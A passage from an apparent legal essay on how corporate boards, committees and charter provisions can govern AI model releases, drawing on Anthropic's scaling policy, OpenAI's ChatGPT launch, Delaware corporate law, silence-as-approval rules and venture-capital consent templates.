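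Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether the argument plays a "major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so one of the two people who would otherwise approve the report may also decide whether the board votes on it. A drafter could avoid this by sending the directors every Risk Report that uses the argument and letting them decide how large a role it plays.

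The board's power over amendments is broader. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The 2025 policy had the same rule, so if Anthropic followed it, the directors approved the 2026 rewrite that removed their notice before deployment. They can use this power to refuse to loosen a threshold or weaken a procedure, but not to hold back a model that meets the existing policy.

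They may have to use it again soon. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing a TechCrunch report on the company's amended stock offering documents, reports that Anthropic was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its models. Anyone relying on version 3.4 may want to check whether a newer one has replaced it.

#### What directors might not hear

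Directors who depend on management's reports also depend on its judgement. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes Risk Reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out one threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

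An outside reviewer, METR, later disagreed with one such judgement. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, long after management should have sent the August report to the directors.

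Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

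Meeting this threshold makes outside review compulsory for Risk Reports that cover such models and omit important information from the public version, but it doesn't give the board a vote on releases. The reviewers may receive a report up to a week after the directors do, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete outside review before the board's review, which would let directors read the reviewers' objections along with the report.

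Under version 3.4, the directors receive internal feedback, which may include dissent, but no one has to tell them who disagreed. Management also can't report a problem it hasn't noticed. According to UA.News, Anthropic acknowledged in its offering documents that it hadn't always immediately identified significant acceleration in its model development. That is a good reason to give directors direct contact with the people running the tests.

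### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said on a podcast in 2024 that the company hadn't told the board in advance and that the directors learned about it on Twitter. Altman, president Greg Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board and presumably knew about the launch, so Toner's complaint was probably about the outside directors. If a notice clause requires telling only "the board", a company could argue that telling three executives with board seats was enough, so the clause should name every director as a recipient.

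Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board by 2024, replied that the company was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the earlier board did not fire Altman over concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. Taylor's reply defended Altman's return but didn't address whether the outside directors had known about ChatGPT. Toner's claim that they had not still depends mainly on her own account.

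Advance notice might not have changed anything. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and built it on a model from its existing GPT-3.5 series, so outside directors might have seen little reason to object. A rule that required notice only of new models might not have covered the launch, because the important change was who could use the technology and how easily. A notice clause, like an approval right, therefore needs to cover wider access as well as new models.

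### Whether notice is a form of control

The argument against calling notification a form of control is that management can listen to every objection and launch anyway. If Larkmoor's directors receive a package on the 10th and four of the seven support the launch, the other three can't stop it. Notice can even help management, because after an accident the chief executive can point out that the directors had the test results for ten days and raised no objection. Larkmoor's rule should state that receiving a package doesn't count as approving the release, and directors with concerns should put them in writing.

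The opposing view is that every other right depends on notice, because a board can't veto a launch it doesn't hear about in time. OpenAI's directors had the power to fire Altman in November 2022, but if Toner is right, the outside directors couldn't have used it to stop the ChatGPT launch because they didn't know about the launch beforehand.

This is true of a veto, a delay right and a reversal right. It isn't quite true of affirmative approval, because management must ask the board for a vote before it can launch, and that request gives the board notice.

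Larkmoor therefore doesn't need a separate notice clause for the six releases a year that require a vote, but it still needs its rules on what the package contains and how long directors have to read it. The fourteen minor releases do need a notice clause, whether the committee relies on a veto or a reversal right. Five days would be enough to call a meeting before launch if a director reads the package on the day it arrives or the day after.

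## When the board is silent or cannot meet

A board may receive an evidence package in good time and still not respond. The directors may have read it and found no reason to object, left it unread, or lacked a quorum. Without a default rule for these cases, management will probably interpret the silence in whatever way keeps the launch on schedule.

### Five defaults

A default rule should determine both whether the model is released and whether management's request stays open. For example, Larkmoor's committee might receive a package on the 10th for a launch on the 20th but be unable to meet until the 23rd.

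| Default | On the 20th | What follows | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | The model stays in, and the request stays open | The committee approves on the 23rd | $30 million |
| Deemed approval | The model goes out | The committee can act only if it holds a reversal right | None |
| Lapse | The request expires | Management resubmits that day, and the committee takes its full ten days | $100 million |
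| Automatic extension of five days | The deadline moves to the 25th | The committee approves on the 23rd | $30 million |
| Substitute decider | The decision passes to someone else | The substitute approves on the 21st | $10 million |

A default of "no release" protects users when the committee is absent, but it also lets directors block a launch without giving a reason. A lapse rule has the same weakness and is more burdensome, but it forces management to bring fresh test results. This is useful after a long silence, when the old results may no longer reflect what people can get the model to do.

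An automatic extension only postpones the problem, so the rule must also cover what happens when the extra days run out. Having a substitute decide does produce a decision, but much depends on who the substitute is. If it is the chief executive, the rule amounts to deemed approval, except that the chief executive signs it.

### Why silence is not a vote

A Delaware board can act only by a vote at a meeting or by unanimous written consent, as the law firm Reed Smith (2020) notes, so it cannot act by staying silent. Investors can agree by contract that their own silence counts as consent, but a clause stating that Larkmoor's committee "shall be deemed to have approved" a release treats the committee as having voted when it did not.

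Deemed approval can still work if the board conditionally delegates its authority in advance. In January, Larkmoor's directors could vote to let the chief executive make a minor release once the committee has had the package for five days and no member has objected in writing. The January vote then authorizes the release, and the committee's silence in June satisfies a condition of that vote. The safer wording is therefore "the chief executive may release the model if", followed by the conditions.

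The board can withdraw the chief executive's authority by another vote, even during a review period. If the charter itself requires a committee vote, a board resolution can't waive it, so any exception has to go in the charter. The board can make the authority depend on almost any fact. For example, one member's email is not a committee vote, but the January resolution can provide that such an email ends the authority, which would let a single worried director stop a minor release without calling a meeting.

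### When too few directors remain

In *Applied Energetics v. Farley* (2020), the Court of Chancery held that a company's only remaining director, acting without a quorum, lacked authority to issue himself 25 million shares or award himself a salary of $150,000 a year. According to Midpage's case summary, the bylaws set the quorum at a majority of the three board seats, so two directors had to attend. After a resignation left George Farley as the only director, he signed one consent as the board and another as the compensation committee.

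A drafter shouldn't rely on a one-person committee once the full board has lost its quorum. National Law Review's *Chancery Court Holds Under-Manned Board's Acts Were Invalid* notes that Farley was also the sole member of the compensation committee, but that did not make the share issue valid.

The court left open whether it might later validate what Farley had done. Since 2014, sections 204 and 205 of Delaware's corporation statute have allowed directors, stockholders or the court to repair certain defective acts. McLaughlin and McGovern (2020) explain that these sections cover acts without proper authorisation but not acts beyond the corporation's power. A court can still settle who owns shares years later, but it can't retrieve a dangerous model released on one director's signature, so later repair would do little for anyone the model has harmed.

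A lone director usually has the better option of filling the vacant seats first. Section 223 lets the remaining directors do this, even if only one is left, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. The enlarged board can then vote on the release with a proper quorum.

### Emergency bylaws

Section 110 of the same statute allows a board to adopt emergency bylaws for use during an attack on the United States, a nuclear disaster, an epidemic or a similar catastrophe. While the emergency lasts, these override the ordinary bylaws and the charter. They can provide that any officer or director may call a meeting, that whoever attends is a quorum, and that people on a list the board approved beforehand may serve as temporary directors.

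Unless a company has provided otherwise, section 110 fills an emergency quorum with the officers present, in order of rank. That is a poor rule for releases. If only two of Larkmoor's seven directors joined a call, along with the finance chief and the head of product, those two officers would count as directors for the meeting, making a quorum of four, and could vote on a launch they had proposed.

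Larkmoor's emergency bylaws should therefore name outside stand-ins, such as retired independent directors, and bar officers from counting toward a quorum for release decisions. They could also let an emergency quorum stop or withdraw a model but not approve a new one, because an emergency that keeps directors from meeting will seldom be a good reason to release one.

Section 110 doesn't cover a director's illness, resignation or missed flight, and it's unclear whether it would cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face. The ordinary bylaws therefore need a rule for absences too.

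### Anthropic's two-member committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026, Reuters reported, in a story carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL, that the committee's two members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Later press coverage has not reported a change, but the board could add a member at any time, so readers who need the current membership can check Anthropic's latest filings.

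Under Delaware's ordinary rule, the two-member committee can't act if either member is absent, because one member is not a majority. Written consent doesn't help, because both must sign. Both must also vote yes for a proposal to pass. If Narasimhan attended but abstained on a drug-discovery model because he runs a drug company, the proposal would fail even if Liddell voted for it.

Section 141 lets a board name alternate committee members, who replace anyone absent. This is better than lowering the quorum to one in Anthropic's bylaws, which would let one person decide alone. If each director independently has a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable on a given day, a two-member committee will lack a quorum 19 per cent of the time. One alternate reduces that to 2.8 per cent. The bylaws or the committee's written mandate may already provide for alternates.

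If the committee is absent, an ordinary launch probably goes ahead by default. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes the committee as helping to oversee model safety and security, while the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on deployments. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on releases.

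Silence does not count as approval for a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, because the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it "explicitly". But Sharma asks who makes sure the company has those approvals before it proceeds, and an approval right gives little control if nobody has that job.

Anthropic's full board can also deadlock. Anthropic listed seven directors when Narasimhan joined in April 2026. Jay Kreps resigned in May, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* listed six directors around the time of the October filing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that under the charter in force before the company's stock market listing, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

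That let the chief executive decide in the board's place. If six directors had split three to three over a Risk Report that Amodei had already approved, he could have broken the tie in favor of approval, though the trust would still have had to approve separately. The post predicted another charter amendment before the listing, so the rule may have changed. A company that wants a tie to block a release should make sure its charter gives nobody a casting vote on releases.

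### Silence rules in government

American law has attached consequences to official silence for a long time, and some of those rules have gone through hard tests.

**Drug trials.** A company that wants to test a new drug on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration. The trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". After a hold, the company must wait until the agency tells it that the trial may proceed. Larkmoor could copy this rule for minor releases. A launch could go ahead if no board member objected during the waiting period, but after an objection it would need approval by a board vote.

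Under a 1938 US law, an application to sell a drug took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acted. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received the application for thalidomide. She repeatedly found it incomplete, and each resubmission restarted the 60 days. The drug never reached general sale in the United States, while in other countries it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the FDA's approval before a drug could be sold, and that requirement still applies.

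Kelsey's case is a good argument against deemed approval for dangerous products, because the public's protection depended on one persistent reviewer. It also shows the value of a completeness rule, which let her hold out.

Companies planning a large merger must notify the federal competition authorities and usually wait 30 days. If the authorities formally request more information, the wait usually continues until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied. The companies may then close the deal, but the authorities can still sue to undo it. Larkmoor's rules should likewise let the committee withdraw the model later, even if the committee missed the deadline to object.

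A company that wants to sell stock to the public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). By law the statement takes effect 20 days after filing, and an amendment generally restarts the count. Companies almost always give up this automatic start by including a "delaying amendment". Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, has one on its opening pages. That amendment postponed the effective date until Anthropic filed a further amendment invoking the 20-day rule or the SEC set a date.

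The SEC normally declares a company's registration statement effective, even though the statute would let it take effect after 20 days without SEC action. During the government shutdown of October 2025, when most of the SEC's staff were on leave, some companies left out the delaying amendment and went public after the 20 days had passed. A board may likewise adopt a deemed-approval rule it never expects to use, but a release may then depend on that rule when the directors are away.

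If the US president neither signs a bill nor returns it to Congress within ten days, not counting Sundays, it becomes law. But if Congress has adjourned and so prevented the bill's return, the president's silence stops it from becoming law, which is called a pocket veto.

The parallel with a board is loose, because with a presidential veto the absent party is Congress, not the president, who makes the decision. Larkmoor can still use the distinction by treating silence as permission when the committee was able to meet and as a refusal when it wasn't. It should also name someone who can always receive an objection. In *Wright v. United States* (1938), the Supreme Court held that a president could deliver a veto to the Senate's secretary during a three-day recess.

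### Calculating the better default

The choice between "no release" and deemed approval depends on three quantities. Let q be the chance that a release should be stopped, given that the directors have been silent. Let H be the harm if it goes out anyway, and D the cost of delaying a release that was fine. Deemed approval then loses qH on average, and "no release" loses (1 − q)D. "No release" is the better default when

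qH > (1 − q)D, or equivalently q > D / (H + D).

Suppose a release that should have been stopped costs $5 billion (H), and delaying one that should have gone ahead costs $50 million (D), which is five days of delay at Larkmoor. The threshold is then 50 / 5,050, so "no release" is the cheaper default if more than about 1 per cent of releases should be stopped. If one in twenty should be stopped, deemed approval costs an average of $250 million per release and "no release" costs $47.5 million.

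The threshold changes a lot with the length of the delay. Sharma recommends that a company's finance chief model a 90-day delay before the company approves a launch. At Larkmoor, a delay of that length would cost $900 million.

| Harm if a bad release goes out | Threshold for a 5-day delay | Threshold for a 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 33% | 90% |
| $1 billion | 4.8% | 47% |
| $5 billion | 1.0% | 15% |
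| $50 billion | 0.1% | 1.8% |

The top row supports deemed approval for minor releases, where both the harm and its probability are small. For a major release with H at $5 billion and q at 5 per cent, "no release" remains the better default until needless delay costs $263 million, or about 26 days. A longer absence calls for a substitute who can read the package and vote, because releasing the model without that review would still carry the same 5 per cent risk.

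The value of q depends on why the directors are silent. Suppose 5 per cent of releases should be stopped, and a committee that reads the package objects to 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. If that committee is silent, q is 0.05 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9), or about 0.6 per cent. This is below the 1 per cent threshold, so deemed approval is the better default. If the committee couldn't meet and nobody read the package, its silence is no evidence about the model, so q is still 5 per cent and "no release" is the better default. "No release" is also slightly better if the committee reads the package but catches only 80 per cent of bad releases, because q after silence is then about 1.2 per cent, and few boards know their catch rate precisely enough to distinguish 80 per cent from 90.

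The formula also assumes that the committee will find the fault once it meets. If it finds only half of the faults, the threshold for the $5 billion case doubles to about 2 per cent.

The answer may differ if the board counts only the company's own losses. If Larkmoor would pay only a tenth of the $5 billion and strangers would bear the rest, its private H is $500 million and its private threshold is 9 per cent. At a q of 5 per cent, the board would choose deemed approval if it counted only the company's losses, but "no release" if it counted everyone's.

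### Urgent security fixes

When a release fixes a flaw that people are already exploiting, the calculation favours releasing it, because waiting also causes harm. Suppose a flaw in Larkmoor's filter does $100 million of damage a day, so that a five-day wait costs $500 million, while a badly made fix would do $200 million of harm. Management should release the fix unless the probability that the committee ought to stop it is above 500 / 700, or 71 per cent. For example, if OpenAI had needed to give three days' notice of a board vote before returning to the earlier version of GPT-4o, users would have kept the faulty version for longer.

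The exception should be narrow, because an executive could call almost any update a security fix. Larkmoor's rule could be limited to changes that cut off access, strengthen a safeguard or restore the last approved version. A newly trained model that closes a flaw may also be more capable, so it would still need a vote, at short notice if necessary.

Before a fix goes out, the heads of security and testing should both sign off on it, and the record should name them and give their reasons. Sharma proposes much the same for any override of a pause, so that a chief executive can't proceed first and explain later. The company should tell the directors about the fix the same day. If they then do nothing, the fix should stay in place, because an automatic expiry would reopen the flaw.

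### How people game deadlines

Any deadline with a consequence gives someone a reason to manipulate it. Management could use most of the tactics below, and directors could use the others.

| Tactic | What it achieves | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Management sends an incomplete package | The period runs while directors lack the evidence | The period starts only when the head of testing certifies that the package is complete |
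| Management sends the package just before a holiday | The deadline passes while directors are away | Holiday periods don't count |
| Management sends several packages at once | Directors can't read them all | One major package per ten-day period, unless the committee agrees to more |
| Management substitutes a newer version near the deadline | Directors have reviewed the wrong model | A new version restarts the period |
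| A director who favours the launch stays away | The committee has no quorum, so no objection can pass | Silence permits a release only if a quorum was available |
| A director who opposes the launch stays away | The committee can't approve it | An alternate takes the seat, and the minutes record the absence |
| Directors keep asking for more documents | The period never starts | Members get two days to send one list of missing items |

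Excluding holidays from the ten-day period can be expensive. If a package arrives on 23 December, the period ordinarily ends on 2 January. If the days from 20 December to 3 January don't count, it ends on 13 January, and the extra 11 days could cost Larkmoor $110 million. Management can avoid this cost by sending the package by 9 December.

Limiting document requests to a single list also has a drawback. Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly asking for more information, and such a limit would have weakened her position. The limit does less harm at Larkmoor, where a major release can't go ahead without a vote, however long the questions continue.

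### A model clause

Larkmoor's board could adopt the following bylaw. "Major release" means a release of a kind that needs a committee vote, and "minor release" means any other release.

1. **Review period.** The review period is ten days for a major release and five days for a minor one. It starts when every committee member has received the evidence package and the head of testing has certified that it is complete. Members have two days to send one list of missing items, and the period restarts when management supplies them. A new version of the model also restarts it. Days from 20 December to 3 January do not count. Management may submit only one major release in any ten days unless the committee agrees otherwise.
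2. **Major releases.** Nobody may make a major release until the committee, or a substitute under paragraph 4, has voted to approve it. Silence is not approval. If nobody has voted within 30 days after the review period ends, the request lapses and management must submit a new package.
3. **Minor releases.** The chief executive may make a minor release when the review period ends if no committee member has sent the company secretary a written objection, and if the secretary has recorded that a quorum was available to meet during the period. Otherwise paragraph 2 applies. The board may withdraw this authority at any time.
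4. **Substitutes.** The board shall name two independent directors as alternate members of the committee. An alternate takes the place of any member who is absent or has a conflict of interest. If the committee still has no quorum three days after the review period ends, the decision passes to the full board.
5. **Ties.** A tied vote does not approve a release, and nobody has a casting vote.
6. **Security fixes.** The heads of security and testing may together authorise a change that only cuts off access, strengthens a safeguard or restores the last approved version. They shall record their reasons before the change takes effect and tell every director the same day. The change stays in place unless the committee votes to end it.
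7. **Emergencies.** During an emergency under section 110, the directors who attend a meeting are a quorum for stopping or withdrawing a release, but not for approving one. No officer counts as a director for this purpose merely because of their office.
8. **Later withdrawal.** The end of a review period does not limit the committee's power to withdraw a model after release.

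## Making the right binding, with investor consent rights as a model

Larkmoor's model clause is a bylaw, and many Delaware companies let their directors amend the bylaws. If four directors met, three of them could vote to repeal the clause, and the chief executive could launch the next morning. A release right needs to be hard for the people it restrains to remove, and how hard that is depends on which document contains the right.

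### Seven places to write a release right

The ranking runs from the easiest place to undo to the hardest.

| Where | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | What a court can order on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Published policy | Management or the board, as the policy provides | A state attorney general, where the law makes the company follow its own policy | A fine |
| 2. Board resolution | The board, by ordinary vote | The board, which can dismiss an officer who disobeys | Damages from the officer, if the company sues |
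| 3. Committee mandate | The board, by ordinary vote | The board, usually at the committee's request | The same as for a resolution |
| 4. Bylaws | Stockholders, and directors if the charter allows | Stockholders | Compliance, or a ruling that the act was invalid |
| 5. Certificate of incorporation (charter) | Directors and stockholders together | Stockholders, especially a class that holds the right | Compliance, or a ruling that the act was void |
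| 6. Contract | The parties | The parties and any named beneficiary | Compliance, or damages |
| 7. Agreement with a public authority | The company and the authority together | The authority | Compliance, and any penalty the law allows |

A published policy comes first because the company that wrote it can rewrite it, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it removed the provision for notifying the board before deployment. Policies now have some legal force in California, where the Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A delay of about two and a half hours costs Larkmoor $1 million, so the fine alone wouldn't make it wait.

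A board resolution binds the officers, but the directors can reverse it at their next meeting. A committee's written mandate is hardly safer. If Larkmoor's safety committee blocks a launch, the four directors who don't sit on it have enough votes to take away its power to block launches.

Bylaws are stronger if the charter stops the directors from amending them, because changing them then takes a stockholder vote. The charter itself changes only if the directors propose an amendment and the holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it, or a larger share if the charter requires one. The need for stockholder approval is a real obstacle in a company with many owners, but it does little to stop founders who hold 60 per cent of the votes, unless a separate class of stock must also agree.

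The top two options, a contract and an undertaking to a public authority, depend on someone outside the company to enforce them. A contract binds the company only as far as the other party wants to enforce it, so a promise to a friendly investor may be less binding than a bylaw. A public authority is harder to buy off, and OpenAI's board can't vote to cancel the company's undertakings to two attorneys general. But an attorney general may decide not to enforce an agreement, and the public generally can't compel enforcement.

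A drafter can use a charter, a contract and a board policy together. The charter can contain the prohibition, the contract can give an outsider the money and information to enforce it, and the policy can hold the details that change every few months.

### How venture investors do it

Venture investors have worked on a similar problem for decades. After they invest, they depend on founders who could issue more stock, borrow heavily or sell the company on bad terms. They usually buy preferred stock, which has rights that the founders' common stock lacks. These rights include protective provisions, also called reserved matters, which forbid the company to do certain things without the investors' consent.

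The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), an American trade association, publishes templates for these deals. Morgan Lewis' *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents* (2024) calls them industry-standard. NVCA announced revisions to the five main documents on 2 October 2025, and its *Model Legal Documents* web page still presented those revisions as the latest a year later. The current set includes a charter and an investors' rights agreement, which is a contract between the company and its investors.

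**The barred actions.** The September 2023 edition of the charter template, NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, shows how the list works, although anyone copying its wording should check it against the October 2025 edition. While a stated number of preferred shares exist, the company may not do any of the following without consent:

- merge, liquidate or sell itself;
- amend the charter or bylaws, at least in ways that hurt the preferred stock;
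- create new stock, or buy back existing stock outside a few exceptions;
- borrow above a set amount;
- create a partly owned subsidiary;
- change the number of directors.

The events that require investor consent are mostly rare, and a lawyer can usually tell whether one is about to happen. Investors tend to ask for a short list of these events in a company's first funding rounds and a longer one later, according to Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet*.

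**The consent threshold.** Consent comes from the "Requisite Holders", which the NVCA (2025) voting agreement template defines as the holders of a majority, or some other percentage, of the preferred stock, with all series counted together. The percentage determines who has a veto. Suppose three investors hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent of Larkmoor's preferred stock. If consent takes a majority, any two of them can give it, so none can block a deal alone. If it takes two-thirds, the first two must both agree, so either of them can block a deal alone but the third can't.

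**Approval by investors' directors.** Some matters instead need approval from the directors whom the investors have put on the board. The April 2024 investors' rights agreement from NVCA (2024) listed such matters, including hiring or firing executives and selling important technology outside the ordinary course of business. The list applied only while an investors' director was in office. The October 2025 agreement has no such list. The charter can still require director approval, and Baker Donelson's *NVCA Revises Model Forms Post-Moelis Ruling* describes a definition of "Requisite Directors" there.

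Stockholders may generally use a consent right in their own financial interest, while a director owes duties to the company and all its stockholders, according to NVCA's notes to the charter. The notes describe approval by the investors' directors as a compromise between a stockholder veto and an ordinary board vote.

**Notice.** The October 2025 investors' rights agreement (NVCA, 2025) counts an email as notice when it is sent, if that is during the recipient's business hours, and otherwise on the next business day, unless the recipient actually receives it sooner. A copy to the recipient's lawyer doesn't count. At Larkmoor, an evidence package that arrives by email late on Friday the 10th might start the ten-day period on Monday the 13th. That would delay the launch from the 20th to the 23rd, at a cost of $30 million. To avoid the delay, Larkmoor would have to argue that somebody read the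 email on Friday night.

**Deemed consent.** The charter template requires a vote or written consent, so an investor who ignores a request hasn't agreed to it. The investors' rights agreement treats silence as a waiver in one case. If the company hears of an improper transfer of an investor's rights and doesn't promptly object in writing, the company loses its right to object. A release right can be written the same way, so that the protected party never loses its right by staying silent.

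**Acts without consent.** The charter template offers optional wording that makes an unapproved act "null and void ab initio", meaning that it never had legal effect. According to NVCA's notes, this wording stems from *Fletcher v. ION* (2010). ION had issued promissory notes without the consent required by the terms of its preferred stock. The Court of Chancery refused to cancel them because money could compensate the investor, while cancellation might have bankrupted the company. According to NVCA's notes, Delaware courts have since declined to weigh the harm to each side in this way where the text itself makes the act void, but section 204 still lets a corporation ratify some void acts afterwards.

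### A sample release clause

One item in the charter template bars the company from issuing or distributing cryptocurrency tokens, directly or through a subsidiary, without the approval of the Requisite Directors. This comes close to regulating a product launch. Replacing tokens with AI models, and the Requisite Directors with Larkmoor's safety committee, gives the core of a release clause.

The clause also needs someone outside management to enforce it. Suppose Larkmoor creates a nonprofit Safety Trust and issues it a single Class S share, which pays no dividends, can't convert into other stock and has no vote on directors. Larkmoor's charter could then provide:

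1. **Prohibition.** While the Class S share exists, Larkmoor shall not release a covered model, directly or indirectly, by merger, licence, transfer or otherwise, or let an affiliate do so, before the safety committee has approved that release.
2. **Covered model.** A covered model is (a) a model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations or (b) any other model that reaches a danger score listed in the Schedule. A later version counts as a new model if any of its danger scores is at least 20 per cent above the last approved version's.
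3. **Release.** To release a model is to put it into use for the first time, open it to a broader kind of access, weaken a safeguard on which the committee relied, or let it work inside the company without a person checking each step.
4. **Approval.** Approval takes at least two yes votes at a committee meeting, after the review period for that version. Silence is never approval.
5. **Urgent fixes.** Paragraph 1 does not apply to a change that only cuts off access, strengthens a safeguard or restores the last approved version, if the heads of security and testing sign it first and tell the directors and the trust the same day.
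6. **Breach.** An unapproved release is void, and no officer has authority to make it. Larkmoor shall end all access that it controls within 24 hours. The trust may ask a court to order this without proving a financial loss.
7. **Waiver and change.** Nobody may waive this article, before or after a release. An amendment to it, or a change that narrows the Schedule, requires the trust's written consent. The trust may not take money or anything else of value in return.

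#### The prohibition

The phrase "While the Class S share exists" replaces NVCA's condition that enough preferred stock is outstanding. Investors' preferred stock normally converts into common stock when a company lists on an exchange, which ends the protective provisions. The Class S share can't convert, so the prohibition would stay in force after a listing.

"Release" means the launch itself, so Larkmoor's engineers can prepare a launch while the committee is still reviewing it. NVCA similarly reworded its own provision in 2023 so that a company needs consent to carry out a restricted act but can take preliminary steps, such as a board vote, without breaching the provision.

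"Directly or indirectly" and the words after it keep Larkmoor from avoiding the restriction by acting through another company or transaction. In *SBTS v. NRC Group Holdings* (2019), the Court of Chancery found that preferred holders' protective provisions didn't cover a merger that turned their stock into common stock of a new parent company. Without these words, Larkmoor could transfer a model to a sister company and let that company launch it. "Affiliate" covers parent and sister companies as well as subsidiaries.

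The clause doesn't bind individuals. NVCA's notes describe the same problem with tokens, which executives might issue in their own names, and suggest adding a matching promise to the executives' employment agreements. An engineer who can copy the weights should also sign such a promise.

#### Covered models

Anyone with the training records can check a model against the figure of 10^26 operations, which California's act also uses. But the figure does not measure what a model can do, and a company may find ways to train a dangerous model with less computing. Part (b) covers such a model based on its test results. Those results depend on who runs the tests and how hard they try, so neither part would be enough alone.

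Vaguer wording, such as "significantly more capable models", would invite a dispute at every launch. Earlier NVCA templates had a similar problem with two terms, changing a company's principal business and entering a new line of business. NVCA's April 2024 agreement refers instead to material changes to the approved budget, to reduce ambiguity and make the provision easier to administer.

The danger scores belong in a separate Schedule because tests go out of date quickly, and few companies would want to hold a stockholder vote each time they replace a test. Delaware law allows a charter to depend on facts outside it if the charter clearly states how those facts affect its terms. The committee can tighten the Schedule alone, but it needs the trust's consent to loosen it. Otherwise, management could press the committee to raise a threshold the week before a launch.

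#### Urgent fixes

The exception follows Larkmoor's bylaw, but it matters more in a charter because the directors can't suspend a charter requirement by resolution when something goes wrong at night. The most important word in the exception is "only", because it excludes a new model that has a stronger filter but is also more capable.

Telling the trust the same day gives it a chance to challenge a false label. If Larkmoor described a new product as a security fix, the trust could go to court that week.

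#### Breach

Declaring a release void has less effect than declaring a share issue void, because a court can treat shares as if they had never existed but can't undo a launch in the same way. Declaring a release void can still cancel a licence that Larkmoor had no power to grant. After an ordinary launch, the main remedy is the duty to end access within 24 hours.

It's uncertain how a court would respond if the trust asked it to enforce that duty. The cases NVCA cites on void acts concern transfers of stock and of interests in a company, so a judge might not extend them to a product launch. If the judge weighed the harms as in *Fletcher*, Larkmoor would point to its losses of $10 million a day and to customers who had built products on the model. The trust could answer that money can't repair its loss, because it has lost no money and exists to protect other people. The sentence about financial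 loss supports that answer but can't bind the judge.

Damages would be a poor substitute because the trust couldn't easily prove a loss. A fixed penalty would deter Larkmoor only if it exceeded what the company gained by launching early, and courts tend not to enforce penalties far above any reasonable estimate of the loss.

### Section 141(a) and the Moelis case

Section 141(a) leaves management to the board, so a right that belongs to the safety committee, which is part of the board, fits easily with that rule. If the Safety Trust itself had to approve each release, an outsider would control a business decision, and Delaware's courts and legislature have recently disagreed about how a company may grant such control.

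Ken Moelis took his investment bank, Moelis & Company, public in 2014. According to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026), he had 96.8 per cent of the voting power, and a separate agreement required the board to get his consent for major moves. A firefighters' pension fund bought stock that November and sued in March 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026), the fund argued that the agreement interfered with the board's management of the company.

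In February 2024 the Court of Chancery largely agreed. Section 141(a) allows exceptions only in the statute or the charter, not in a stockholder agreement. The court distinguished ordinary commercial contracts, which often limit what a board can do, from contracts that set out how the company is governed internally. It held that a governance contract was invalid if it took away the directors' judgement in a very substantial way, and that the founder's broad approval rights did so. The ruling cast doubt on thousands of similar agreements, according to Neff, Gerber and colleagues in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*.

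Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the corporation statute, effective 1 August 2024. The section allows a corporation to make a contract with current or prospective stockholders that restricts what the corporation may do, or requires someone's consent before it acts. The board sets the minimum the corporation must receive in return. The contract can't do anything that the corporation's charter forbids, or that Delaware law wouldn't allow a charter to do. The change didn't apply to lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis case continued under the old law.

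On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Gary Traynor, reversed the decision against the agreement (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, 2026). The court relied on laches, a doctrine that bars claims brought after too long a delay. It did not decide whether the founder's approval rights had been valid under section 141(a). It also avoided ruling on the substance of the amendment to section 122, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026).

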